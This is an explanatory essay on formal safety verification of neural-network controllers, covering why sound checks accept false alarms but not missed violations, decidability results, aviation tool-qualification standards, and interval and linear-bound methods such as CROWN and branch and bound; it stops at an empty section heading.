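# Why safety verification accepts false alarms but not missed violations

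## The two ways a safety check can be wrong

A learned controller is software that decides what a machine does next by a rule learned in training. The rule is usually a neural network, a long but fixed chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions that turns measurements into a command. Researchers have built such controllers for underwater vehicles and for collision avoidance between aircraft. Because nobody wrote the rule by hand, nobody can tell from reading it how the machine will behave in a situation that never came up in training, and testing helps but cannot cover every situation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) note in *Reluplex* that earlier certification work on a collision-avoidance system included 1.5 million simulated encounters, and they argue that even this many cannot rule out a fault in a network between the tested points.

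Safety verification tries to rule out such faults by calculation. A verification tool, or safety check, takes the controller, a model of the machine and a statement of what must never happen, and returns a verdict on a whole range of situations at once. The check can be wrong by raising a false alarm over a safe situation or by missing a violation in a dangerous one. Many methods allow some false alarms in order to rule out missed violations.

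### A robot and a pillar

Suppose a small wheeled robot drives down a corridor towards a pillar. Ten times a second a neural network takes in the robot's position and heading and puts out a steering command. The robot moves accordingly, and the network takes in the new position. Control engineers call the thing under control (here the robot, its wheels and the floor) the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write this loop in two lines, with $N$ for the network, $P$ for the plant, $x$ for the state and $u$ for the command:

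$$u_k = N(x_{k-1}), \qquad x_k = P(x_{k-1}, u_k)$$

The safety property requires the robot's centre to stay at least half a metre from the centre of the pillar. The region being checked is a box of starting states in which the robot is two to three metres short of the pillar, at most 30 centimetres to either side of the corridor's middle line, and heading within ten degrees of straight ahead. The box contains infinitely many states, and it is unsafe if starting from even one of them puts the robot too close to the pillar after some number of steps $k$.

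It helps that this property is easy to write down, because it concerns the distance to a pillar. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that we can't write down the obvious property for an image classifier, since anyone who could state in formulas when a picture shows a dog would hardly need the network.

Current tools return one of three verdicts. The verifier described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) labels them "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". "Verified" means that the tool proved the whole region safe, "falsified" that it found a violation, and "unknown" that it did neither, often because it ran out of time. An engineer who lets the robot drive on an unknown treats it as "safe", even though some of those regions may contain a collision. For "safe" to mean proven safe, an unknown has to count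 as an alarm.

### Four outcomes

If we count unknown results as alarms, a check either clears a region or raises an alarm, and the region is either safe or unsafe.

| | Every run from the region is safe | Some run from the region violates the property |
|---|---|---|
| The check clears the region | correct clearance | missed violation |
| The check does not clear it ("unsafe" or "unknown") | false alarm | correct alarm |

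The same thing in terms of sets: let $S$ be all the starting states from which the robot in truth gets past the pillar, and $C$ the states that the check clears. The missed violations are the states in $C$ but outside $S$. The false alarms are the states in $S$ but outside $C$. A check is *sound* if $C$ always lies inside $S$, and *complete* if $S$ always lies inside $C$. Its *coverage* is the share of the truly safe states that it clears:

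$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{vol}(C \cap S)}{\text{vol}(S)}$$

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A check that never clears anything is sound but has zero coverage, and a check that clears everything is complete.

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, formally define the usual compromise, a "sound but incomplete" verifier. It is a function that returns 1 or 0 for any set of starting states. Every set that receives a 1 must lie wholly inside the successful states, and at least one wholly successful set must receive a 0. Soundness is a much stronger condition than incompleteness, because one missed violation is enough to break it, while one false alarm is enough to make a tool incomplete. The label therefore fits both a tool that fails to certify one safe region in a million and a tool that fails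 to certify nearly all of them. Distinguishing the two requires knowing the tool's coverage, the share of safe regions it certifies.

The size of the regions also affects the number of false alarms. Suppose the robot hits the pillar only if it starts in a sliver at one corner of the starting box. A check on the whole box must reject it. That is correct for the box, but almost all the states inside are safe, and rejecting each of those is a false alarm. If the engineer cuts the box into a hundred smaller ones, the sliver may cause only one or two of them to be rejected, but this requires a hundred checks. Lu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and computing effort, and leave the size of the regions to the designer.

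Coverage is hard to measure because its formula contains $S$, which is unknown, and measuring the unsafe share exactly is harder than finding one violation. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, use samples instead. They trained a network to imitate a slower, exact controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step, and simulated both from many starting points. They then measured the fraction of the exact controller's successful starting points that fall inside the safe set they computed for the network. This resembles coverage, but the fraction is lowered both by false alarms and by starting points where the network itself fails and the exact controller does not.

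### Words that change sides

The term "false positive" can mean either a missed violation or a false alarm, depending on whether "positive" stands for "safe" or "fault found". Karg and Lucia use it for a starting state that the method classifies as safe but that leads to a violation, which they call the worst case. In static analysis, which examines program code without running it, a false positive is a warning about a fault that is not there. The terms "false alarm" and "missed violation" avoid this ambiguity.

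"Sound" and "complete" also vary in meaning. Katz and colleagues use them as logicians do: a procedure is sound if every answer it gives is correct, whichever answer that is, and complete if, for every problem, some sequence of its steps leads to an answer. When a tool that is sound in this sense gives an answer, that answer is neither a false alarm nor a missed violation, but the tool may take impossibly long to give one. Newcomers can misread the output. The tool searches for a violation, so UNSAT ("no solution exists") is the desired result, and SAT means that it found a violation.

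### Why no check avoids both errors

No check for computer programs in general can be sound and complete and always finish. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The robot example can be used to give a short version of the argument. Given any program that doesn't use the motors, we can write a new one that first runs it to the end and then drives the robot into the pillar. The new program is unsafe if and only if the original halts. A check with all three properties could therefore determine whether any given program halts, and it is a classical result that no algorithm can do this.

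Rice's theorem does not apply to a single pass through a neural network, because the pass contains no open-ended loop. For networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, an exact answer can always be computed. A ReLU passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If we fix which of the two each ReLU does, the whole network becomes a linear function. Checking whether some input in the box leads to a forbidden output is then a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. But there are up to $2^n$ ways to fix $n$ ReLUs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives this as one reason why general-purpose solvers fail on large networks, since they may end up going through every combination.

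Katz and colleagues stated that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in the worst case. Their proof had gaps. It relied on guessing a violating input and then checking it, without showing that such an input can be written with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, supplied the missing bound and repaired the rest. They also found that simplifying the network hardly helps, since the problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. The classification applies to the question "is there a violation?". A violating input is a short proof of "yes", but nobody knows of an equally short proof that would work for every "no", the answer that shows a region is safe.

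The worst case does not always occur in practice. Reluplex, the tool of Katz and colleagues, delays splitting a ReLU into its two cases for as long as possible, and many ReLUs never need to be split. They tried it on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which in principle allows about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations. They tested ten properties, each on the networks it applied to, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in five. Four of the five timeouts were on one property about distant, slow intruders, for which the 41 successful proofs took about 110 hours in total. Reluplex is complete in theory, but the time limit left the five checks undecided, and a user who treats them as alarms may be accepting five false ones.

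All but one of the 36 violations concern a single property. Katz and colleagues report that the behaviour behind them, a tendency to repeat the previous advice, turned out to be acceptable. The violations were still not false alarms, because the networks did break the property as written, which was stricter than it needed to be.

Verification tools have become much faster since 2017. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe can process tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor, splitting a region further wherever the result is inconclusive. It still needs "inconclusive" as a third verdict, alongside "safe" and "unsafe".

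The obstacle that Rice found returns once the network is back in the loop. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can decide, for every network controller, whether the loop ever reaches a forbidden state. The plant in their proof only copies the command into the next state. The network's three inputs and three outputs represent the current line of a very simple program and the values of its two counters, and each pass through the loop carries out one instruction. The halting problem is undecidable even for programs this simple, so the question about the loop is undecidable too.

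Limiting the number of steps makes an exact answer possible again in principle. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) establishes how hard the problem then is for ReLU networks only four neurons wide, applied repeatedly to their own output. It is NP-complete when effort is measured against the number of steps, and NEXP-complete, so provably harder than anything in NP, when effort is measured against the number of digits needed to write that number down. It is therefore hard but possible to decide whether the robot will avoid a collision for the next fifty steps, whereas no general method can decide whether it will avoid one forever. Both proofs use networks built for the purpose, which look nothing like a trained controller. They rule out a tool that is right about every network, but a tool may well settle the question for the particular network that steers the robot.

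Many networks use smooth functions such as the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent instead of ReLUs. For these, it is not known whether an exact verification method exists, even for a single pass. Isac, Zohar and Barrett (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, showed that this question is equivalent to an open problem posed by the logician Alfred Tarski. Bournez and colleagues define a decidable version with a tolerance, in which the tool must answer correctly only when the output comes within a distance $\delta$ of the forbidden set or stays more than $2\delta$ away from it. In between, either answer is acceptable. This version is NP-complete even for networks six neurons wide.

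### Answers that err on one side

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is always right, but it allows one whose errors are all of one kind, and the choice of kind depends on which error does less harm. Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed a general theory of such tools, abstract interpretation, in a 1977 paper. The tool calculates with descriptions of values, such as the interval "between 0 and 1" in place of a number. For every operation in the program, the analyst supplies a counterpart that works on descriptions. The resulting description must cover everything the real operation could produce. If each step meets this condition, so does the whole chain. The result is an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones.

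A safety check can easily include impossible values. Suppose the robot's software copies its sideways offset $x$, which is between 0 and 1 metre, into a second variable $y$ and then computes $x - y$. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic does not track that the two variables are equal, so it returns the whole range from −1 to 1. If a safety property required the difference to stay below half a metre, the check would raise a false alarm.

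Suppose the robot's closest distance to the pillar really lies between 0.6 and 0.9 metres over the whole starting box. A tight calculation might return 0.55 to 1.0, which stays above the required half metre, so the check clears the box. A coarser one might return 0.4 to 1.2, which dips below half a metre, so the check raises a false alarm. Now suppose one starting state in the box brings the robot to within 0.45 metres. Every over-approximation must contain 0.45, so none can clear the box. Because the check over-approximates where the robot can go, the set of starting states it clears is an *under-approximation* of the safe ones, meaning that it contains only safe states but perhaps not all of them.

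Simulation can make the opposite error and miss a violation. A batch of simulated runs under-approximates the robot's behaviour, so any collision in it is real (as far as the simulator is accurate), but runs that nobody tried may still contain collisions. More computing does not remove this limit when there is no bound on the number of steps. Schilling and Zimmermann show that, for a certain class of plants, a search that covers all starting states and goes one step further each time will find a collision if there is one, but will never stop if there is none.

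## Why the two errors are treated unequally

The usual reason for preferring false alarms to missed violations is that they do less harm. When the check on the robot wrongly rejects a starting box, an engineer spends an afternoon on a tighter calculation, or the robot starts from somewhere else. When the check misses a violation, the robot hits the pillar. The stakes are higher for networks like the one that Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* analyses, which estimates how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. The estimate helps to decide between landing and going around for another attempt, so a missed violation could end with the aircraft running off the runway. But the difference in harm does not by itself explain why so many methods rule out missed violations altogether.

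### A threshold from the two costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a region is unsafe, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Clearing the region then costs $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$ on average, and refusing to clear it costs $(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}}$. Clearing is the cheaper choice if

$$p < \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If both errors are equally bad, a check should reject a region when its probability of being unsafe is above one half. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold drops to 1/1,001, or just under 0.1%. (Engineers who train a classifier to do the checking can weight its errors in the same proportion.) As that ratio of harm grows without limit, the threshold approaches zero. A sound check is the limiting case, in which a region passes only if it has no chance of being unsafe.

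For any finite ratio, the rule permits some misses. Suppose a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, and there are 10,000 regions, each with a 0.05% chance of being unsafe, which is about half the threshold. Clearing them all leads to five missed violations on average, which are as bad as 5,000 false alarms. Refusing them all leads to about 9,995 false alarms. A sound check that cannot prove any of these regions safe must refuse them all, which does more harm on average. Anyone who still insists on soundness must either think a miss is much worse than 1,000 false alarms or have a reason other than average harm.

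### One miss makes the claim false

One reason is that a safety claim is universal. For it to be true, the robot must avoid the pillar from *every* cleared starting state. A false alarm removes a region of starting states from the claim but leaves the rest of it true, while a single missed violation makes the claim false.

This becomes a problem when there are many regions. Suppose the check clears 10,000 of them, and each independently has a 0.001 chance of being a missed violation. The chance of at least one miss is

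$$1 - 0.999^{10000} \approx 99.995\%$$

To get this below 1%, the chance per region would have to fall to about one in a million.

Real regions aren't independent, because they share one network and one verification tool. If a single bug in the tool caused all the misses, the chance of at least one could be as low as 0.1%, but any miss would mean that all 10,000 clearances were wrong. The average number of misses is ten in both cases, so the threshold rule already accounts for it. The accumulated chance of at least one miss matters more to someone who needs the whole claim to be true, such as an official who certifies an aircraft, than to a warehouse owner who pays for each dented robot.

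False alarms also accumulate in a tool's list of open reports. *False positives over time* (Chou 2005), a short paper by a cofounder of the bug-finding company Coverity, points out that programmers fix the real defects a tool reports and tend to leave the false ones in place. The accumulated false alarms waste the time of whoever has to read the list, but they don't make any of the tool's clearances untrue.

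### An alarm gets a second look

Engineers can go back to an alarm, but they usually stop working on a region once a check has cleared it. Suppose an engineer runs a quick check on every region, then a slower one on the regions the quick check did not clear. If the two checks can clear the sets $C_1$ and $C_2$, together they clear $C_1 \cup C_2$. When both checks are sound, the combination is also sound and covers at least as much as either check alone. But if the quick check wrongly clears a region, the slower one never runs on it, so the miss remains however good the slower check is.

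*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) describes how Dassault-Aviation combined two sound methods on flight-control software for its Falcon business jets. The engineers wanted to prove a few hundred properties, many of them limits on the values that reach library functions. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them. Automated theorem provers, which are slower to set up, proved the rest, so every property that abstract interpretation had left open was a false alarm.

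Missed violations get no such follow-up. Bessey and colleagues (2010), in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, an account of how Coverity turned a research tool into a product, call missed errors "invisible". A bug in their early research tool made it ignore most uses of arrays for more than nine months. They add that potential customers sometimes discover misses by planting errors in their own code or checking whether the tool finds a bug they already know about.

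The argument depends on having time to check whether an alarm is false before acting on it. When verification runs while the robot is moving, the robot has to respond to an alarm at once, and needless braking can also cause harm.

### Training against the check

Engineers often use a check during design too, changing a controller and checking it again until it passes. This favours unsafe controllers that the check wrongly clears. Suppose that only 1% of the candidate controllers are safe, and that the check clears all of these and 1% of the unsafe ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it clears 100 safe controllers and 99 unsafe ones. A controller that passes is then about as likely to be unsafe as safe, even though the check catches 99% of the unsafe candidates.

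The problem gets worse if the training rewards a good score on the check, because it then favours any controller that scores well, including one whose violations the check misses. A sound check misses none, at least within its model of the machine. False alarms also affect the training, but they push it towards controllers that are easier to prove safe, which may be worse at their task.

Bessey and colleagues describe something similar among their customers, whose managers wanted the number of reported errors to go down over time. At one company, version 2.4 of the tool found about 2,400 errors, and the programmers fixed about 1,200 of them. The company then upgraded to version 3.6, which reported 3,600 errors, and the manager was furious. Some companies avoid this by never upgrading, or by not upgrading before a release, so they keep using a version that misses more errors.

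### Soundness needs a coverage figure

A check that rejects everything is useless, yet it passes all of these tests. It never makes a safety claim false, it never misses a violation, and no amount of training can exploit it. We can measure how much coverage matters with an example of 10,000 equally large regions, 100 of them unsafe, in which one miss again counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

| Check | False alarms | Missed violations | Total cost |
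|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |
| Sound, 80% coverage | 1,980 | 0 | 1,980 |
| Sound, 90% coverage | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| Unsound, 99% coverage | 99 | 1 | 1,099 |
| Clears everything | 0 | 100 | 100,000 |

The sound check's errors do slightly less total harm than the unsound check's when the sound check has 90% coverage, and much more when it has 80%. The two are equal at about 89%. So even when a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, we need to know a sound check's coverage before we can decide whether to prefer it.

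### How aviation standards put it

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011, and its European equivalent is ED-12C. One supplement, DO-333, covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof in place of some testing. A separate document, DO-330, covers the tools engineers use.

*Relation to safety standards*, a page by AbsInt, which sells sound analysers, quotes the wording on formal methods. An analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never confirms a false property. This definition rules out only missed violations, so a method that raises a false alarm by failing to confirm a true property can still count as formal.

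The rule applies to formal methods, not to verification in general. Testing can miss errors, yet it has long been the main way to verify aircraft software. Moy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that there had been no known deaths from software that failed to implement its requirements since DO-178B, the previous version of the aviation software standard, came out in 1992. This is good evidence that checks which can each miss an error may still work well together, although some projects spent up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development. The evidence also comes from handwritten software, where an engineer can trace each requirement to particular lines of code, which isn't possible with the weights of a neural network.

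Under DO-330, engineers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and they do not verify its output separately. Qualifying it means collecting evidence that it can be trusted with the job, and the amount of evidence depends partly on three criteria. *DO-330 Introduction*, from the training company AFuzion, says Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software and which "could insert an error". Criteria 2 and 3 cover tools that "could fail to detect an error", but under Criterion 2 the tool's output also serves to justify dropping or reducing some other step. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, has the same phrase about failing to detect an error. None of the three criteria mentions a tool that reports errors where there are none.

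The standards are stricter about tools that could insert errors than about tools that could miss them. Qualification levels run from 1, the most demanding, to 5. According to a table by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, a tool that could insert an error into the most critical software needs level 1, while one that could miss an error, and whose output justifies dropping other steps, needs level 4. The Forum for Aeronautical Software counts 76 objectives at level 1 and 14 at level 5, where most tools belong. Level 5 requires no evidence of how the vendor developed the tool.

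*Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) examines a way to get stronger evidence for a "safe" verdict. The verification tool writes out its proof as a certificate, and an independent program checks it. Engineers might then have to qualify only the checking program.

Requiring soundness keeps practical formal tools out of the search for extraneous code, meaning code that no requirement calls for. Moy and colleagues explain that any formal tool with few enough false alarms to be practical would miss some of this code. They write that "DO-178C doesn't allow unsound tools", so DO-333 leaves the search to reviews and other non-formal analysis. At Airbus, people look for unreachable code by reading through the program. They can overlook some of it too, so excluding unsound tools does not prevent misses.

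These standards were not written for neural networks. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has since worked with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on how formal methods could help assure machine-learned systems, particularly neural networks.

### The case for fewer alarms

Most software companies have the opposite priority. *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues, 2025) calls sound analysis indispensable in safety-critical embedded systems, but says it has seen little use in desktop and web software, where many companies rely on shallower analyses that leave serious flaws in place.

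Coverity's product is deliberately unsound. In the experience of Bessey and colleagues, people start to ignore the tool when more than 30% of its reports are false. Users who have lost trust dismiss complicated but correct reports as false, which lowers their trust further. The company aims for less than 20% in its established checks, and it typically accepts finding fewer bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms. It also dropped some analyses because users could not understand the reports. Google, which runs many analyses on its Tricorder platform, has had a similar experience. According to a chapter on static analysis on Abseil, a Google site, researchers have traditionally concentrated on reducing misses, but developers often won't use a tool unless its false-alarm rate is low. Developers also react to a correct but confusing warning as if it were false.

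These percentages are shares of the *reports*, so they can be high even when coverage is good. In the example with 10,000 regions, the sound check with 90% coverage raises 990 false alarms and 100 correct ones, so 91% of its alarms are false. To reach 30%, it would have to clear more than 99.5% of the safe regions. Violations are rare in a well-trained controller, and the rarer they are, the harder it is to meet such a limit.

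An alarm that nobody reads can have the same effect as a miss. If tired engineers dismiss one alarm in ten unread, then on average ten of the hundred unsafe regions are missed, compared with one for the unsound check in the table. This is the best argument against a sound but noisy tool. Engineers can guard against such misses by keeping the robot out of every region that has no proof, whatever anyone thinks of the alarm. Users of a bug finder have no such default, since programs with open warnings usually ship anyway.

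How many false alarms people accept also depends on what they are working on. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives*, O'Callahan (2017) recalls that when he was a student, everybody believed a tool needed a low false-positive rate to get any users. By 2017 he saw communities of developers who tolerated high rates, at least in some domains.

*In Defense of Soundiness* (2015), a manifesto from program analysis researchers, defends deliberate gaps on technical grounds. Some programming language features are almost impossible to analyse. The JavaScript command `eval`, for example, runs a piece of text as program code. A sound analyser that cannot work out the text has to assume that the command might do anything, and the manifesto warns that such assumptions can make the results imprecise "to the point of being useless". Many analysers therefore assume that `eval` does nothing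 unless they can work out the text. The manifesto calls an analysis "soundy" if it over-approximates most of a language but leaves out a few well-known features in this way. Its signatories knew of no realistic whole-program tool that doesn't make such choices.

The manifesto defends only some gaps. It asks researchers to state clearly what an analysis leaves out and to measure how much this matters, since a promise that holds "except for `eval`" means little if nearly every large program uses `eval`. There was little evidence on this at the time. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) describes itself as the first systematic attempt to document and evaluate such gaps in an analyser. The manifesto also lists general bug detectors, "as opposed to program verifiers", among the tools that can tolerate gaps.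 Its main technical argument applies less to a neural network, which is a fixed chain of arithmetic with nothing like `eval` in it, than to the ordinary software around the network.

Peter O'Hearn's *Incorrectness Logic* (2020) goes further and gives up on proving safety in order to report only real bugs. Tony Hoare's 1969 logic for reasoning about programs is used to prove that every outcome of a program lies in some set $Q$. Incorrectness logic is used to prove that the program can actually produce every member of $Q$ from the allowed starting states. This makes $Q$ an under-approximation, like a batch of simulated runs. Any collision in it is real, but finding none doesn't prove the program safe. The analysis may skip any part of the program that is too hard to analyze, since this only makes $Q$ smaller.

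Smaragdakis remarks in his lecture slides that a sound verifier is a complete bug finder, because a tool that clears only safe programs must raise an alarm on every unsafe one. Which error is worse depends on what people do when the tool reports nothing. When a bug finder reports nothing, the programmers know no more than before and keep testing, but when a verifier raises no alarm, the robot is allowed to drive. The experience of Coverity and Google is therefore a good reason to keep false alarms rare, but a weak reason to let a verifier miss violations.

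### A sound tool with few false alarms

Astrée shows that a sound analyser can produce few false alarms. Patrick Cousot's group in Paris developed it to prove that control software written in C has no runtime errors, such as division by zero or a number too large for the memory reserved for it. On Airbus flight-control code, it produced few or no false alarms.

Astrée achieves this by using special techniques for the calculations that are common in control software. One example is a digital filter, which smooths a signal by computing each output from earlier outputs and a new input:

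$$y_k = 1.5\,y_{k-1} - 0.7\,y_{k-2} + x_k$$

If the filter starts at zero and the inputs stay between −1 and 1, the output never goes above 10. Plain interval arithmetic ignores how successive outputs are related, so its upper bound nearly doubles at each step and passes 500 after ten. A general-purpose analyser that used only intervals would soon warn of an overflow that cannot happen. An analyser with a suitable description of such filters can prove that the output stays bounded.

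However, somebody has to build this knowledge into the tool. Moy and colleagues consider Astrée a success, but say its developers designed it for a single kind of requirement on "restricted domain-specific software". Otherwise, they say, abstract interpretation tends to produce too many false alarms. Astrée's record also concerns runtime errors, which are much easier to specify and check than whether a machine keeps clear of an obstacle.

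## How bounds on a network's output err only towards alarm

A neural network is easier to over-approximate than most software because it uses only a few kinds of operation. If a verifier can over-approximate each kind, it can compute a range that contains every output the network can produce from a given box of inputs. Any false alarms come from outputs in that range that the network can't produce from those inputs.

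We can follow this by hand in a network with one input, two ReLUs and one output:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$$

Suppose $x$ is the robot's sideways offset and $y$ is the strength of its steering correction. For $x$ between 0 and 1, the second ReLU outputs zero, so $y = x$. Above 1, both ReLUs are active, and $y = x - (x-1) = 1$. The correction grows with the offset until it reaches 1 and then stays there. For offsets from 0 to 2, the true range of $y$ is $[0, 1]$.

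### Interval propagation

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron adds up inputs $h_i$ with weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, and each $h_i$ lies between $\ell_i$ and $u_i$. The sum is smallest when every input with a positive weight is at its lowest and every input with a negative weight is at its highest:

$$\sum_{w_i>0} w_i \ell_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i u_i + b \;\le\; \sum_i w_i h_i + b \;\le\; \sum_{w_i>0} w_i u_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i \ell_i + b$$

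The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the two ends of the result. If the intervals for one layer contain all of that layer's true values, the same is true of the next layer. By definition, the input box contains every input being checked, so the intervals for every layer up to the output contain all the true values.

In the example, the first ReLU receives $[0, 2]$ and passes it on unchanged. The second receives $[-1, 1]$ and outputs $[0, 1]$. Subtracting the second from the first gives $[0-1,\ 2-0] = [-1, 2]$, which contains the true range but is three times as wide.

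All the slack comes from the subtraction. For $y$ to be −1, the first ReLU would have to output 0, which happens only at $x = 0$, and the second would have to output 1, which happens only at $x = 2$. Interval arithmetic again treats the two outputs as independent, although both depend on the same $x$.

The property "$y$ is at least −0.5" means that the robot never steers far in the wrong direction. The property holds because the true output never goes below zero, but the check raises a false alarm because the computed interval reaches −1. The interval's extra width cannot cause a missed violation, because the interval still contains every true output.

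### Cutting the input into pieces

The check can get rid of the false alarm by cutting the inputs at $x = 1$ and bounding each half separately.

| Inputs | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Bounds on $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | $[0, 1]$ | 0 | $[0, 1]$ |
| 1 to 2 | $[1, 2]$ | $[0, 1]$ | $[0, 2]$ |

The lower bound is now 0 in both halves, which proves that $y$ is at least −0.5. Splitting the inputs cannot make the check miss a violation, because every input lies in at least one piece and the check passes only if the property holds on every piece.

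The upper bound takes more work. Suppose the steering motor tolerates a correction of up to 1.1. The inputs from 0 to 1 pass straight away. For a piece of width $w$ between 1 and 2, say from $a$ to $a + w$, the first ReLU can be as high as $a + w$ and the second as low as $a - 1$. The upper bound on $y$ is then $1 + w$, so the piece can be at most 0.1 wide. Repeated halving gives widths of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and then 1/16, the first below 0.1, so the check has to cut the inputs from 1 to 2 into 16 pieces. Counting the failed attempts on larger pieces, it bounds the output 33 times.

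If the motor tolerates no more than 1, interval splitting never succeeds. The output never exceeds 1, but every piece between 1 and 2 has some width, so the computed upper bound on its output is always slightly above 1. The check keeps splitting until it runs out of time and returns "unknown".

### Straight lines instead of intervals

The last property becomes easy to prove if the verifier keeps $x$ in the calculation. Between 1 and 2, the first ReLU outputs $x$ and the second outputs $x - 1$. Subtracting these as expressions gives $x - (x - 1) = 1$, which proves the property for the whole piece at once.

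This works directly only if each ReLU stays on one side of zero. Over the full range from 0 to 2, the input of the second ReLU changes sign, so no single linear expression describes its output. A linear relaxation encloses the output between straight lines instead. For a ReLU with input $z$ between $\ell < 0$ and $u > 0$ and output $h$, the tightest such enclosure is

$$\max(0, z) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-\ell}\,(z-\ell)$$

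The two lower lines, $0$ and $z$, and the upper line through the graph's endpoints form a triangle around the graph. A verifier can give the triangles of all the ReLUs to a linear programming solver, which finds the largest output they allow. This is slow for large networks because each bound requires solving a large linear program.

CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on, reduces the computation by keeping only one lower line, $\alpha z$, with a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. As Li and colleagues describe, the verifier then works backwards from the output and replaces each ReLU with one of its lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line of each ReLU with a positive coefficient and the lower line of each ReLU with a negative coefficient. Each replacement can only raise the bound or leave it unchanged. When the verifier reaches the input, it has a linear expression in $x$, whose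 largest value over a box is easy to calculate.

In the example, the first ReLU simply puts out $x$. The input of the second runs from −1 to 1, so its output lies between $\alpha(x-1)$ and $x/2$. This gives

$$\frac{x}{2} \;\le\; y \;\le\; x-\alpha(x-1)$$

The lower bound is never below 0. The upper bound is at most $2 - \alpha$ for a slope of $\alpha$, so a slope of 0 gives 2, the same as plain intervals. A slope of 1 gives exactly 1, so the verifier finds the true range $[0, 1]$ and proves all three properties without any cuts.

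α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically, using gradient ascent. This search needs no guarantee of its own, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. A poor choice can lead to a false alarm but not to a missed violation.

The limits $\ell$ and $u$, however, must be right. Suppose the verifier wrongly used 0.5 as the upper limit on the second ReLU's input. Its upper line would then be $x/3$, which gives 2/3 at $x = 2$, where the ReLU outputs 1. The verifier would calculate that $y$ is at least 4/3 at that point, when it is actually 1, and could certify a property that the network violates. Li and colleagues avoid this by calculating each neuron's limits with the same sound method, applied to the part of the network that leads up to that neuron. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient in training.

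The method also works for the smooth functions with no known exact procedure, since it only needs a valid line above and below each function. On a stretch where the sine curve bends downwards, for instance, the straight line between the endpoints lies below the curve and a tangent lies above it. Li and colleagues also give lines for products of two variables, so the verifier can bound the plant's equations together with the network.

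### Branch and bound

Linear relaxation can still raise false alarms. If the offset in the example can be anywhere from −1 to 2, the first ReLU's input can also be either negative or positive. Its upper line is now $\tfrac{2}{3}(x+1)$, which gives 4/3 at $x = 1$, while the lower lines of the second ReLU allow it to be zero there. The best upper bound on $y$ over all slopes is therefore 4/3, and the check raises a false alarm for "$y$ is at most 1.1".

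One cut at $x = 0$ removes it. On the left both ReLUs output zero, so $y = 0$, and on the right the verifier already has an exact bound. This combination of bounding and cutting is called branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of pieces not yet cleared, bounds each one, removes those that satisfy the property and cuts the others in two. It returns "verified" only when the list is empty.

The verifier can choose where to cut. Li and colleagues describe one rule that halves the longest side of the box, and another that also considers how strongly the linear bound depends on each input. The second rule halves the side with the largest $|a_i|(u_i - \ell_i)$, where $a_i$ is the bound's coefficient for input $i$. They usually prefer the second rule, although it doesn't always help. A bad cut wastes time but cannot make the verifier miss a violation, because the two halves still cover the whole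 box.

Some tools can cut a ReLU instead of an input, treating negative and positive inputs to that ReLU as separate cases. In the example, cutting the first ReLU is the same as cutting the input at $x = 0$. This makes the method complete in principle, since the network is linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed, but there may be too many cases to check in time.

α,β-CROWN also looks for real violations. Before it computes any bounds, it starts from many inputs in the box and follows the gradient towards the forbidden outputs. It repeats a finer search inside the pieces later on. If the network really violates the property on an input the search finds, the alarm is correct. Any false alarms are therefore among the "unknown" results.

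### Thin margins and many inputs

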